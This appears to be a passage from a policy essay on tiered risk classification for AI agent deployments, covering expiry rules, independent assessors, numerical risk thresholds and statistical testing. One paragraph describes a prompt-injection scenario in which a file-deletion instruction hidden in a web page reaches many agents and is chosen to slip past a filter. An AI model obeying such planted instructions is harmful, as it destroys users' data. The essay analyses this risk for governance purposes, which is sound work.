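- Total use passes 200 million agent-hours a year, at which point the hourly limit has to halve.

Expiry dates are still necessary because a provider may miss an event or prefer to ignore it. Each classification expires after 12 months. If nobody renews it, the deployment moves to tier 3, which gives the provider a reason to renew on time. Without such a rule, metal hip implants in the United States stayed for almost 29 years in a class whose main requirement nobody had to meet.

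The first trigger is expensive, though Levy and Perl also want a system re-certified after any material update. At €1 per agent-hour, the main test costs €3 million, so a provider with a new model every month would pay €36 million a year. A small provider could not afford that, but the committee could let it rely on the model developer's test if its system's permissions and mix of work are no riskier than those tested.

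A provider may move its own deployment to a higher tier at any time, but only an independent assessor may move it to a lower one. The assessor must not have sold the provider other services, a conflict of interest that Jackson and colleagues' participants also wanted to rule out. Neither may change the tolerable number of losses. Only whoever set that number, ideally a public authority, may do so.

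Each decision goes into a public record with the old and new tier, the reasons, the evidence, who asked for the change and any dissent. Some details, such as how to get past the filter, would help an attacker. The workshop's participants favoured sharing a risk model's broad findings widely, but its detailed scenarios, parameters and structure only with trusted technical bodies. The record can follow the same principle if it includes a note of which details are withheld and who has seen them.

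### Should AI tiers have probabilities at all?

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) made the main case for thresholds of this kind. It distinguishes limits on computing power, on capabilities and on risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. Risk is what people care about, and capabilities are a closer proxy for it than computing power is.

A risk threshold also has practical advantages. It can put cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale, so that a company does not spend heavily on the smaller danger. It lets the company choose its safeguards. And a company that writes down its limit before estimating the risk cannot choose a limit to fit the estimate.

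But a company can still adjust the estimate. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that a strict limit gives companies a reason to estimate low, and that estimates for frontier AI are already unreliable. They therefore recommend that risk thresholds "inform" decisions without determining them. A company would use them to help set its capability thresholds, and would base most decisions on those. Crossing a risk threshold could also oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

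AI companies have been slow to state their risk tolerance in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company's framework 10 per cent on whether it stated a numerical risk tolerance, because the framework defined severe harm but gave no probability for it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk.

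Researchers have proposed ways to produce the missing estimates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses bands instead of single figures, which avoids false precision when the data are poor. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes Bayesian networks, diagrams of causes and effects in which new evidence updates the probabilities. These diagrams can include defences. But an event with ten yes-or-no causes may need 1,024 separate probabilities, and a standard network cannot represent a loop in which attackers and defenders respond to each other.

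Levy and Perl propose a statistical test that needs no access to the inside of the model and works best where failures resemble random noise. Their worked example, the braking system, has a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and they propose calculating the number of samples with a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality. If the margin of error has to be as small as 10⁻⁹ per sample, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁸ samples for 99 per cent confidence, which would take more than 70,000 years at a million samples a second. Their framework explicitly excludes malicious attacks.

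That exclusion matters because the most serious objection to probabilities concerns adversaries. The data-loss scheme permits 100 attempts a year. If an attacker hides a file-deletion instruction in a web page that 1,000 agents read on the same morning, that morning produces ten years' worth of attempts, and the attacker will have chosen a command that the filter misses. Three million test hours without an incident are no evidence against this, because nobody was attacking the system during the tests. Jackson and colleagues add that attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month, while most risk models describe a single moment. The AI models also change, so a frequency measured in spring may describe a product that nobody uses by autumn.

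*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It argues that a probability must refer to a defined event, and that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI. It still proposes making estimates, with one team writing detailed scenarios of catastrophe and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimating the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta. Such estimates cover only what somebody has thought of, which fits a warning from Jackson and colleagues' workshop that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk.

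The strength of the objection depends on the hazard. Accidental data loss happens often enough to count, the filter records near misses, and a wrong estimate shows up within weeks. For such a hazard, a numerical risk limit should determine the tier, which is a larger role than Koessler and colleagues would give risk thresholds in general. None of these checks is available for an engineered pandemic. If its tier were based on a number, the main effect would be to benefit whoever produced the most convenient estimate, so severity and capability are the better basis.

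Even there, an estimate published as a range would be useful. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can disagree widely about the expected damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. If so, the company can tell which safeguard to build first, even if nobody knows how much risk will remain afterwards.
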